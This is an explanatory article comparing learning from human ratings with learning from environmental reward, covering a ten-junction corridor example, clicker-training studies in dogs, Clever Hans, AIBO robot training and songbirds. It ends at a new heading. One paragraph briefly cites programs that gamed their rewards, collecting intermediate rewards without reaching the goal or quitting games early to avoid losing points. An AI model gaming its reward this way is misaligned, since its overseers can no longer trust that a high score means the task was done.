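# Learning from human ratings and learning from environmental reward: how much experience each needs and how raters mislead

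## Two kinds of feedback and how their cost is counted

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner, such as an animal, a child or a computer program, improves by acting and finding out how well it did. The feedback can come from the environment, as when a rat finds food, a chess program wins or a piece of software passes its tests. It can also come from a person's judgment, as when a dog trainer uses a clicker or paid raters grade a chatbot's answers. Both kinds work, but they differ a good deal in how much experience the learner needs and in the mistakes they lead to.

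### Basic terms

Someone is learning to bake bread in an unfamiliar oven. The *state* is the current condition of the kitchen, such as how firm the dough is and how hot the oven is. Each *action*, such as kneading for another minute, waiting, or putting the loaf in, changes the state. An *environment step* is one action and the observation that follows it, and an *episode* is one pass from flour to finished loaf. A *policy* is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is. In baking, nearly all of the reward comes at the end, when somebody cuts the loaf.

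A learner that chased only the next reward would never knead, because kneading is tiring and pays nothing on the spot. The thing to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step *t* as

r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.9⁹ of its face value, or about 0.39.

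Suppose the loaf comes out dense. The learner may have used too little yeast, cut the rise short, or set the oven too low. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called *credit assignment*, and if the only feedback is a single verdict on the finished loaf, the learner has to do all of it alone.

### Ratings, comparisons and rewards

An experienced baker who presses the dough and says "good" is giving a *scalar rating*, which is one number, or one good/bad signal, for one piece of behaviour. If she instead looks at two doughs and points to the better one, she is making a *preference comparison*. Each recorded judgment is a *label*, and the person who supplies it is a *rater*, or a trainer when she responds live. The taste and texture of the loaf are the *environmental reward*, which the task produces whether or not a baker is present.

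When the baker approves the dough, she is predicting that the loaf will come out well if the learner carries on sensibly. The environmental reward stays at zero until the loaf is done. A rater who knows which actions lead to which results can therefore do part of the learner's credit assignment in advance.

Algorithms differ in whether they use this. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into two groups. Some treat the person's signal as a reward that judges only the current decision, so the learner adds up the ratings it expects over time. Others treat it as a *value*, an estimate of the return that will follow, so the learner assumes the rater has already looked ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. In tests with simulated feedback that the paper describes, whether an algorithm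 converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind it assumed.

A rater who scores one item at a time has no fixed reference point, so she has to keep her scale steady from day to day, whereas a rater who compares items can judge them against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that people generally find comparisons easier to give and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency, but that each one carries relatively little information. Judgments of single steps are the easiest to learn from but the most tedious to give. Judging a whole episode gives the rater more context but leaves credit assignment to the learner.

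Engineers usually collect a limited number of human ratings of a program's behaviour and use them to train a *reward model*, a function that predicts how the rater would judge new behaviour. The program then learns by using the model's predictions as its reward.

### Three counts of cost

"Sample efficiency" is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. The term is vague unless the writer specifies what is being counted, which could be at least three things: environment steps, labels or human time.

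A method can use less of one resource because it uses more of another. Comparisons of short clips are the standard example. Zhang and colleagues note that the labels can number as little as 1% of the program's actions, but that watching and choosing between two clips may take more time or thought than rating one action. Conversely, a person who rewards every action live reduces the number of environment steps needed but has to be present throughout. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as usually impractical, partly because of the effort and partly because the learner has to wait for each rating.

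Ten thousand steps take little time or computation in a fast simulator. On a physical robot, the same steps cause wear, require supervision and might break the robot's arm, so a few hours of human feedback may be less expensive.

### A corridor of ten choices

An artificial example makes the counts easy to compare. A corridor has ten junctions. At each one the learner turns left or right, and either turn leads to the next junction, which looks the same whichever way the learner turned. Exactly one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences is correct. At the end of the corridor, the learner receives a reward of 1 if all ten turns were correct and 0 otherwise.

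A learner that turns at random succeeds once in 1,024 episodes on average, which is 10,240 environment steps. The chance that it gets no reward in the first 1,024 episodes is 0.37. Keeping a list of failed sequences and never repeating one roughly halves the average number of episodes needed, but one more junction doubles it again. A corridor of twenty junctions has over a million sequences.

Theorists have long used puzzles like this. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents one as the "combination lock", in which a learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess every choice at once. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of two-way choices and finds the same exponential growth for undirected exploration. In both versions a wrong choice ends the episode. The corridor deliberately omits that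 clue, because a learner could otherwise note where the episode stopped, turn the other way next time, and reach the reward by the eleventh episode at the latest. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that in the ordinary lock, a visible jump off the good path rules out many candidate policies at once. Its harder variant hides the jump.

If a rater who knows the way also rates every turn, the learner knows the whole sequence after one episode and ten labels, because with only two options, "wrong" is as informative as "right". It then collects the reward in its second episode.

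Whitehead (1991) proved a similar result for a learner searching a space of states for a single goal. If random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the space. With a critic who says yes or no after each action, it grows at most linearly with the number of states. The critic can stay silent much of the time, but the bound then rises in proportion. Whitehead also noted that the feedback arrives after the learner has moved on, so it helps fully only if the learner can return to the state it concerns. In the corridor, the learner can do so by starting a new episode.

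Comparisons of whole runs fall in between. Suppose the rater watches two complete runs and picks the one with more right turns. The learner can start from any sequence, change the first turn, ask which run was better, keep the winner, change the second turn, and so on. That takes ten comparisons and eleven runs. No scheme can guarantee the answer with fewer than ten, because a reply with two possible values can at best halve the list of candidates, and 1,024 candidates take ten halvings. (Some studies let raters answer "equal" as well. Three possible replies would lower the floor to seven.)

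Ratings and comparisons both need ten labels here, but they differ on the other two counts. If each step takes a second to watch, the rater spends ten seconds on the ratings and two hundred on the comparisons, because each comparison requires watching twenty steps.

The comparisons also work only because the rater can see partial progress. If she knew only which runs had earned the reward, nearly every pair would be two failures, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

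### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Halving the number of candidates takes one *bit* of information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the general rule that identifying which of *K* known environments the learner faces takes at most log₂ *K* bits. For the corridor, *K* is 1,024, so the maximum is ten bits.

A signal with two outcomes does not always deliver a full bit. If the learner passes with probability *p*, the average information in the result is the entropy

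H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

An episode's result gives exactly 1 bit of information on average when the success rate is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. At the lower rate, a success gives 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each failure adds little because it was expected. For random play in the corridor, where *p* is 1/1,024, an episode gives about 0.011 bits on average. One accurate rating of one random turn gives around ninety times as much.

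The formula has practical uses. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on programming and mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward, using eight attempts per problem. Their method learns from differences within each group of eight, so it learns nothing when all the attempts fail or all pass. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups would fail completely. Even a group with one success in eight has an entropy of only 0.54 bits per attempt. Zhu and colleagues pushed groups towards a 50% pass rate. When most attempts failed, they restarted the model partway through one of its own successful attempts, and when most passed, they restarted it partway through a failed one. On a software benchmark, the smaller of two models reached the score range of ordinary training in half the time.

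In the corridor, this would mean starting the learner at the tenth junction with the first nine turns already made correctly. It then succeeds half the time, and one episode is enough to determine the correct tenth turn. But someone must first find the nine correct turns. Zhu and colleagues could do this because their models already solved some problems occasionally.

The entropy of a feedback signal is an upper limit on how much information a learner can get from it. If a rater labels by tossing a fair coin, each label has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the corridor.

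### A rater who is wrong one time in ten

If each rating is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In the other 65% or so of cases, the learner learns a sequence that earns nothing, even though the rater judges 90% of turns correctly on average.

With three ratings per step and a majority vote, thirty labels in all, each step comes out right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.75. Five ratings per step, fifty in all, raise the probability of getting all ten right to 0.92. Some repetition is unavoidable because, by the entropy formula, a label with a 10% error rate carries at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, so reliably finding a ten-bit answer takes at least about nineteen labels.

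A learner can spend the extra labels more cleverly than by asking three times everywhere. Zhang and colleagues give a formula from an algorithm called Advise for the probability that an action is good, when a teacher who is correct with probability *C* has labelled it "right" Δ times more often than "wrong":

P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

At *C* = 0.9, a two-to-one vote is right with probability 0.9, the same as a single label, while a three-to-nothing vote is right with probability 0.999. So it makes sense to stop early when the labels agree and ask again when they split. If the learner keeps asking about each turn until one verdict leads by two, it gets all ten turns right with probability 0.88, which is higher than with the fixed vote, and it uses fewer labels, about 24 on average.

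Environmental reward can also replace extra ratings. The learner first tries the sequence implied by its ten fallible ratings. If that earns no reward, it tries the ten sequences that differ from it in one turn. The chance that all ten ratings are correct is 0.35, and the chance that exactly one is wrong is 0.39, so the learner succeeds within eleven trials with probability 0.74, almost the same as with thirty ratings. Trying the 45 sequences that differ in two turns as well raises the probability to 0.93.

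| Method | Environment steps | Labels | Seconds of watching | Chance of finding the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play until the first reward | 10,240 on average | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate rating of each step | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Accurate comparisons of whole runs | 110 | 10 | 200 | 1 |
| One rating per step, 10% wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Three ratings per step, 10% wrong | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0.75 |
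| One rating per step, 10% wrong, then up to eleven trials | up to 120 | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |

All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is optimistic. A rater who mistakenly believes that the seventh turn is left will give the same answer every time, so a majority vote over that rater's answers will confirm the error. A rater with different beliefs might catch it, and the missing reward at the end of the corridor will reveal it. Whitehead limited his method to skilled and attentive critics because poor feedback biases the learner in the wrong direction.

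### What the corridor leaves out

The corridor is an unfavorable example for environmental reward, mainly because the reward is all or nothing rather than because it comes late. If the learner received one point per correct turn and saw only the total at the end, ten episodes would be enough. The first would give a total, and each of the other nine would change a single turn to show whether the original choice was correct. The learner could then work out the last turn by subtraction.

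Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a single total at the end of an episode is almost as good as separate rewards for every step if the task has good "coverability", which means roughly that one modest spread of experience can represent whatever any candidate policy might do. The guaranteed number of episodes then grows by a factor of about the episode's length. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise found no inherent statistical gap between the two kinds of feedback under suitable coverage conditions. But Chen and colleagues also built a two-step task in which the reward has *d* unknown quantities, and a learner given only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in *d*, while a learner given step-by-step rewards needs roughly *d*². These results don't address a rater's foresight, because the step rewards in the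 proofs are parts of the final total. In the corridor, those parts are all zero until the last turn.

The corridor's reward is also correct by construction, but real rewards often are not, because a person has to define the score and can get it wrong. If an automatic kitchen scored loaves by height, a learner would soon learn to make tall, hollow bread. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases of this from simulations and games, including programs that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an automatic check on final answers is hard to cheat "when the verifier is trustworthy", which is an important condition.

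One worry about ratings is that the learner can never surpass the rater. In an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call an expert's verdict on an action "prejudgement". They argue that relying on it usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the learner cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. The rater with the wrong belief about the seventh turn imposes this kind of ceiling. But the ceiling is set by the rater's judgment rather than her skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on video games in which programs trained by human feedback played better than the people who trained them.

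Silver and Sutton accept some human judgments as rewards from the environment, such as a person's report of whether a cake was tasty. The baker who approves the dough is predicting how the bread will turn out, and may turn out to be wrong once it is baked, whereas the person who eats the bread is reporting a result. If the purpose of the baking was to please that person, their rating is the environmental reward, and a loaf they dislike is a failure even if it scores well on height, weight and crumb.

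## Clicker training in dogs and in a robot dog

A trainer who rewards a dog only for spinning in a full circle may wait a long time for the first spin. *Shaping*, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner popularised in the mid-twentieth century, shortens the wait. The trainer rewards successive approximations to the target: at first a slight turn of the head earns a treat, then the dog must turn its shoulders, then a quarter circle, and so on.

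Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dog makes the full turn by chance once in 1,000 movements. Three smaller steps lead to the turn, and the dog makes each one about once in ten movements after the previous step has become a habit. Waiting for the full turn takes 1,000 movements on average, while waiting for the three steps in order takes 30. Even if each step takes ten rewards to become a habit, the trainer waits through about 300 movements at most. As in the corridor, the saving comes from a person recognizing partial progress.

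### What the click adds

A clicker is a small handheld device that makes a sharp double click. The trainer first clicks and immediately feeds the dog, usually about twenty times, until the dog expects food when it hears the sound. Then the trainer waits for the wanted movement, clicks the instant it happens, and gives the dog food. Once the dog makes that movement reliably, the trainer clicks only for something closer to the target behaviour. The trainer adds the command word last, when the dog already performs the whole behaviour.

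Psychologists call the food a *primary reinforcer*, because a hungry dog values it without training, and the click a *secondary reinforcer*, because the dog values it only after it has been paired with food. The click is a scalar rating with one positive value, and the only alternative is silence. The food is also evaluative feedback, since the dog gets it when a person approves. A trial that compares a clicker plus food with food alone therefore compares two ways of delivering the same human judgment. Trainers in these trials normally shape both groups, so the trials can show whether the click helps, but they don't test shaping or human feedback in general.

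The argument for using a click is that late food slows learning and an immediate signal reduces the problem. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes a 1948 experiment in which G. R. Grice taught rats to choose between black and white. The median rat needed 20 trials when food came immediately and 580 when it came five seconds late. When the food was late but a signal came straight after the correct choice, the median rat needed 155 trials, so the signal removed about three quarters of the extra trials caused by the delay. Delay also affects dogs. Lord (2011) trained dogs to touch a wand with their noses for dry food and found that a two-second delay slowed learning and sometimes prevented it.

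Feng and colleagues give three explanations for how a signal could do this. Under the *reinforcing hypothesis*, the click itself becomes a small reward, so it should be able to teach something new without food. It can, but only for a while. Skinner paired a sound with food 60 times for four rats, then gave them a lever that produced only the sound. The rats pressed it eagerly at first but had nearly stopped within 30 to 50 trials. In a later study, horses pushed a flap more often for a food-related signal than for a neutral one during the first half hour, but not during the second.

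The *marking hypothesis* is that a striking event makes the animal search its recent memory, so that whatever it just did stands out. If so, a marker would work without ever having been paired with food, and even if it also followed wrong choices. In one maze experiment, rats that got a sound, a light or a touch after every choice, right or wrong, learned in fewer trials than rats that got nothing. But in a 1991 experiment by Ben Williams, a signal helped only when it followed correct choices and not wrong ones.

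Under the *bridging hypothesis*, the signal fills the gap between the act and the reward, which implies that a longer sound should work better than a short one. Robert Rescorla found this in pigeons, although a longer sound might simply be a bigger secondary reward. If bridging were the main mechanism, a whistle would be a better tool than a click because it can last longer. Feng and colleagues think the reinforcing hypothesis fits the laboratory evidence best, though the other two may also play a part.

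### Trials with dogs

Trainers claim in their manuals that clicker training speeds up learning. Only one of the five studies of companion and farm animals that Feng and colleagues found in 2016 supported this claim, and it was on dwarf goats.

*Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time* (Smith and Davis, 2008) reports one of the earliest trials to compare a clicker with food alone in dogs. Smith and Davis taught 35 basenjis at home to touch a traffic cone with their noses on command. The 18 dogs in the clicker group needed 51.9 trials on average, and the 17 in the food-only group needed 61.9. If the clicker made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time (P = 0.086). The difference in training time, about six minutes against just under eight, was even less certain. The clicker might save ten trials, but the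 study was too small to establish whether it does.

An apparent benefit of the click could also come from having any signal at all, so Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, added a group that heard a spoken word. They trained 51 dogs, 17 per group, to open a bread box by pushing up its handle with the nose. One group got a click and food, one got "Bravo" and food, and one got food alone. Each dog trained until it succeeded in eight of ten consecutive attempts. The groups didn't differ detectably in the number of attempts or the time they needed to reach the first success, or to get from there to the criterion. A week later, 48 of the 51 dogs opened a slightly different box, and the groups again didn't differ in speed.

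Chiandetti and colleagues point out a possible flaw in their comparison. The trainer bent towards the feeding spot before putting food down, and the dogs could see it, so the "food alone" group may have had a signal all along. If so, owners may not need a clicker, but the trial is a weaker test of whether signals matter.

The largest set of trials is in *The click is not the trick* (2021), by Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues. They used shelter puppies with no sign of earlier training, one trainer, and the same three kinds of feedback, with the sound "chee" as the spoken signal. In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer over up to 50 trials. The required sit started at one second, rose by three seconds after three correct sits in a row, and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row. The food-only puppies reached longer sits than the "chee" puppies. The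 clicker puppies came in between and didn't differ reliably from either group.

The next two experiments used tasks in which a clicker was more likely to help. In one, 75 puppies had to touch a cone while the trainer stood increasingly far away, up to nearly six metres. In the other, 90 puppies had to find out which of five wooden blocks to touch, so precision mattered. Neither experiment showed a significant difference. Gilchrist and colleagues had enough puppies to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. They also timed the food in a sample of the videos and found that it arrived after one to four seconds on average in every group. The clicker puppies got it slightly sooner than the food-only puppies in the first experiment (2.5 seconds against 3.1), but not in the other two. Gilchrist and colleagues suggest that pressing a clicker might delay the treat when the trainer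 is already standing next to the dog.

Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020), in *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies (Canis familiaris)*, gave 30 puppies 50 trials each to progress through seven steps towards a "stay". According to Gilchrist and colleagues' summary, puppies trained with food alone got significantly further than those trained with a clicker, and the groups did not differ on a second task, waving a paw.

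For an ordinary trick at close range, then, the clicker gives no measurable saving in trials or in time.

The exception so far is a task in which the reward has to reach the dog from a distance. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) trained 28 young Labradors to find a scent in a row of boxes and sit facing the right one. The reward was a ball, and half of the dogs heard a click before getting it. In the last stage, each dog worked off the leash with the trainer at a distance. It had to sit within 60 centimetres of the box, turn towards it within three seconds of sniffing it, and hold the pose for two seconds. The clicker group finished that stage in 36 trials on average and the ball-only group in 68.2. The true gap is probably larger, because five ball-only dogs reached the limit of ten sessions without meeting the standard.

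The four earlier stages showed no significant difference. The averages for all five stages add up to about 212 trials with the clicker and 257 without, which is 18% fewer rather than nearly half. The clicker dogs were no better at detecting the scent, but they sat closer to the box and faced it more often, in 92% of test trials against 69%.

The timing explains this fairly well. The click came about one second after a correct response, but the ball came more than three seconds after it in both groups. While waiting, a ball-only dog could look round at the trainer or back up to catch the ball, and the ball then rewarded those movements too. One dog started lifting a paw. In these cases the trainer judged the response correctly, but the reward came late and reinforced the wrong behaviour. The trainer was highly experienced and knew which group each dog was in, so other trainers may get a different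 result.

The click is also useful when there is no food to give. Smith and Davis stopped giving their dogs food rewards after training, and the clicker group kept touching the cone for more trials than the food-only group. When Lazarowski and colleagues withheld the ball for ten trials, the clicker dogs signalled 98% of the targets and the others 85%. In both studies the clicker dogs still heard clicks, so they had lost only half of their usual feedback. Skinner's experiments with rats suggest that the effect would not have lasted.

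### When one experience is enough

Delaying the consequence by five seconds multiplied the number of trials Grice's rats needed by 29. But the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that rats tolerate far longer delays when they learn to avoid a taste that was followed by illness. A rat that drinks sweetened water can learn to avoid the taste after one bout of illness, even if the illness begins an hour or more after the drink.

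How quickly an animal learns depends on what it has to connect. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but still drank when licking set off the light and noise. The rats that had been shocked did the reverse. All the rats had experienced the same taste, light and noise, so the difference came from which of these they tend to connect with each kind of harm.

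This is credit assignment with most of the possible causes ruled out in advance. A rat makes hundreds of movements in an hour but may try only one unfamiliar food, so if it treats only foods as possible causes of nausea, it has one candidate. Ruling out other causes in advance also means that rats can be confidently wrong, like a person who catches a stomach virus after a seafood dinner and can't face prawns for years.

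The number of trials an animal needs to learn also depends on how far apart they are. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water arrived. Some mice waited longer than others between one reward and the next tone.

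| Wait before the next tone | Pairings needed to learn | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

(The last column is the product of the other two and leaves out the few seconds each pairing takes.) When rewards were half a minute to ten minutes apart, the mice learned after about an hour and a half, however many rewards they got. Taking away nine out of ten rewards did not slow their learning. This rule fails when rewards are an hour apart, where it predicts 1.3 pairings but the mice needed 3.6.

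Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice that got only six closely spaced pairings a day, the same number as the ten-minute group, still learned slowly, so the ten-minute group didn't learn faster because its mice were fresher or thirstier. Keeping the mice with six closely spaced pairings in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no difference. Neither extra tones that predicted nothing nor unannounced drops of chocolate milk slowed the ten-minute group to the one-minute group's pace. The speed of learning depended mainly on the time between sugar rewards.

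Their preferred explanation is that the brain learns backwards from rewards. At each reward it updates an estimate of how often the tone came first, written p(tone | reward). It then converts this into the more useful forecast of how often a reward follows the tone:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) / p(tone).

The conversion only makes sense if all its terms cover the same stretch of the past. If rewards are ten times rarer, that stretch contains a tenth as many updates, so each must count for ten times as much. The same group had earlier proposed a model along these lines, and it reproduced the pattern. They could not reproduce it with even the best version they found of a standard reinforcement learning model, which learns forwards from each tone.

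The number of trials is therefore a poor measure of how fast an animal learns unless the time between them is also given. Burke and colleagues' mice got sugar without having to do anything, so the exact rule may not hold for tricks. But Gilchrist and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which dogs trained once or twice a week learned to stay in a basket better than dogs trained daily. Fewer sessions save an owner treats and effort, but they don't necessarily teach the dog sooner.

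### Clever Hans and the Brelands' raccoon

In a well-known case from Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten misjudged what his horse had learned. He had trained the horse, Hans, for years with food rewards, and Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Von Osten believed that Hans could calculate. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

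Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads rose slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners were unaware of these movements.

Von Osten's rewards could not have revealed this, because stopping when the questioner's head moved earned Hans the same food as doing the sum would have, as long as the questioner knew the answer. More lessons would only have made Hans better at reading people. Telling the two policies apart requires a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, such as the one Pfungst created. Dog researchers still take this precaution. In Lazarowski and colleagues' test after training, the handler did not know which box held the scent, yet both groups of dogs found more than 90% of the targets.

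Keller and Marian Breland worked with Skinner and then started a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. They were among the first to use a clicker-like signal to train animals at a distance. Their 1961 article, "The Misbehavior of Organisms", describes a different problem, in which animals learned a trick and then got worse at it.

A raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It managed this with one coin, though it was somewhat reluctant to let go. With two, it would not give them up and spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box, as a raccoon does when it cleans a crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but over some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

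The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for this shift from a learned act towards what the species naturally does to get food. The drift is hard to explain if reward alone determines behaviour, because the animals lost food by it. No trainer had rewarded the rubbing or the rooting, and better judgments from the trainer would not have prevented them. The coin had come to stand for food, so the animals treated it like food. The same kind of built-in connection lets a rat learn about poison in one meal, but it can also spoil a trick that took weeks to teach.

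### Clicker training for AIBO

Sony's AIBO, a four-legged robot the size of a small dog, had many built-in movements, some of which its owners almost never saw. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues proposed teaching it unusual actions with clicker training, a method used by dog trainers. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent, *Training of autonomous robots* (2004), gives the details.

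Kaplan and Oudeyer first tried the simplest method, letting the robot act at random and naming each behaviour when it happened. This worked badly once there were many behaviours, because the trainer had to wait too long for the right one. Shaping requires some way to define which behaviours are closer to the target behaviour, so they drew a graph. Each point is a behaviour, such as standing, sitting or kicking, and each line is a possible change from one behaviour to another, with a probability attached.

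For the robot dog, the word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo!" replaces the food. The robot can learn the meaning of "good" much as a dog does, through more than 30 pairings with "Bravo!". A quicker method is for the trainer to press the robot's left front foot twice, which makes it register the next signal as its clicker.

In the patent's example, the trainer wants the robot to dig, which it does sitting down, with its left front paw. The robot starts out standing. It walks and then kicks, but the trainer stays silent, so it tries something else. When it sits, the trainer says "good", and the robot starts trying behaviours that connect to sitting. It pushes with both front legs and hears nothing. It raises its left paw as if to wave, hears "good" again, and moves on to other behaviours that use that paw. When it digs, the trainer says "Bravo!" and then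 the command word. The robot blinks to show that it has registered a word and waits to hear it again.

The command could still mean either the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging, or only the digging. To find out which, the robot repeats the full sequence and waits for a "Bravo!". If none comes, it drops a step and tries again, until it gets a "Bravo!" or only the last behaviour is left.

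In this example, only three labels, two "goods" and one "Bravo!", are enough to get the robot to dig, but the trainer has to watch throughout because silence is also a signal. The method also relies on a great deal of prior design. Kaplan and Oudeyer programmed the robot to explore nearby behaviours when it hears "good" and to store what it has just done when it hears "Bravo!", so the words work more like instructions than rewards. Later experiments with virtual dogs tested this distinction. The robot never estimates a return, and it can only find and combine movements it already has.

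The graph also causes errors because the trainer can't see it and has to guess which behaviours lie close to the goal. A person might reasonably say "good" to a kick because it uses the correct leg, even though the robot still has to sit down. Kaplan and Oudeyer found that people disagreed about which changes felt natural, especially when the designers had linked two behaviours by purpose rather than posture. They addressed this by making each "good" raise the probability of the change just before it, so that the graph gradually adapts to its trainer.

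They asked several people to train the robot. The participants understood the method easily, treated it as a game, and competed to teach the strangest behaviour. Many started with digging and turned it into something odder. But the patent doesn't report the number of trials or the training times, and it doesn't compare the method with any other. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who later taught a program Tetris through button presses, noted in 2009 that the AIBO work had no explicit measure of performance. The experiment shows that people can train a robot with a clicker, but it doesn't show that this saves time or effort.

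### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and Kaplan also ran an experiment without a trainer, working with Verena Hafner. In their "playground experiment", published in 2007, an AIBO sat on a baby's play mat with toys within reach, including one it could bite and one it could swat. It could also turn its head, and in one version it could make sounds near a second robot that imitated them. Nobody told it what to do, and it earned no points for playing with the toys.

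The reward came from the robot's own predictions. Before each action, it predicted what its sensors would register afterwards, and then it measured the error. It sorted its experiences into groups of similar situations, splitting a group in two when it grew too large, and kept a separate record of errors for each. The reward for acting in a given kind of situation was the *learning progress* there:

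learning progress = average error a while ago − average error recently.

The robot usually chose the action with the highest expected progress, but occasionally acted at random to find new possibilities. Researchers call this kind of reward *intrinsic motivation*.

Measuring progress as the drop in prediction error steers the robot away from activities where its predictions don't improve. A robot that looked for large errors would keep watching a flickering television, which it can never predict, and one that looked for small errors would keep watching a blank wall. If the error for biting a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the progress is 0.2. The error might stay at 0.9 for the television and 0.01 for the wall, so progress is zero for both. Once the robot can predict the toy well, progress on the toy also falls to zero and the robot moves on.

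The behaviour changed in a fairly regular order. At first the robot moved at random. Then it spent spells doing mainly one thing, such as looking around or biting, regardless of where the toys were. Next it aimed its actions at objects but often chose the wrong ones, for example trying to bite the toy that it could only swat. Later it used the action that worked on each toy. In the version with the second robot, it eventually concentrated on making sounds towards its neighbour, which answered. No one had programmed this order, and it varied somewhat from run to run.

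This used no labels and no human time beyond setup, but it took many more environment steps than the few tries in the digging example. It also left the trainer without control over the result. The robot learned how its actions affected the things around it, which a trainer could build on, but an owner who wanted it to dig on command would still have had to teach it.

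## Young songbirds and infants that learn from a listener's reactions

The robot in the playground experiment ended up making sounds towards a neighbour that answered. Similarly, young songbirds and human infants practise sounds for weeks or months, and listeners' reactions affect which sounds they settle on, even though nobody rewards them with food for a good one.

### Cowbirds and the wing stroke

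Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a young male grows up with foster parents that sing a different song. Meredith West and Andrew King found that males from North Carolina that grew up with females from Texas came to sing with what a popular account, *Learning to Sing*, calls "a distinct Texas twang", even though female cowbirds don't sing. This result didn't fit what most biologists believed in the 1980s, which was that songbirds learned by imitating adult males.

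In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting West and King 1988*, West described how she and King looked for the explanation. They put each young male in a soundproofed chamber with two adult females and recorded them from about nine to eleven every morning, all spring. They saw nothing unusual live, but in March 1987, when they played a videotape slowly, they saw a female flick one wing away from her body in response to a song. This *wing stroke* lasts about a second, and a male that saw one sometimes jumped off his perch.

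West and King published the finding in *Nature* in 1988, along with a test of whether wing strokes predicted a song's effect on other females. They played recorded songs to females that were ready to breed. Without male company, such a female either arches her back into the mating posture or doesn't react. *Singing, socializing, and the music effect* (West, King and Goldstein, 2003) calls a song's power to produce the posture its *potency*. Songs that had drawn wing strokes were more potent than songs that hadn't.

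The environmental reward here is mating, which is rare. West and colleagues note that a male may sing thousands of songs between matings, even to a female he has been with for weeks. Females' wing strokes begin well before the breeding season, so they give him an early prediction of that reward, as pressing the dough does for the baker. His prediction is probably better than the baker's, because females supply both the wing strokes and the mating.

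Females ignore most songs, so wing strokes are uncommon. A male can still learn from them which song a female prefers, because he has only four to seven songs to choose between. Suppose a female flicks her wing at one song in a hundred (an invented rate), and only ever at her favourite. The male then waits 100 songs on average for the first wing stroke, which identifies the song she likes. He can sing hundreds in the first hours after dawn, and West and colleagues observed that males repeat a song that has just drawn a wing stroke.

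The 1988 playback test shows that wing strokes predict mating, but not that they change how a song develops. Smith, King and West (2000), in *A role of her own*, followed young males from their first rambling practice to a fixed adult song. Half lived with females from their own area and half with females from a distant one. The males with local females saw more wing strokes, reached mature song sooner, and sang more potent songs. However, the experimenters chose which females each male lived with but did not control how often those females stroked their wings, and females reacted more to males that turned to face them. An attentive male might earn more reactions and, for separate reasons, learn faster.

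### The yoked control in zebra finches

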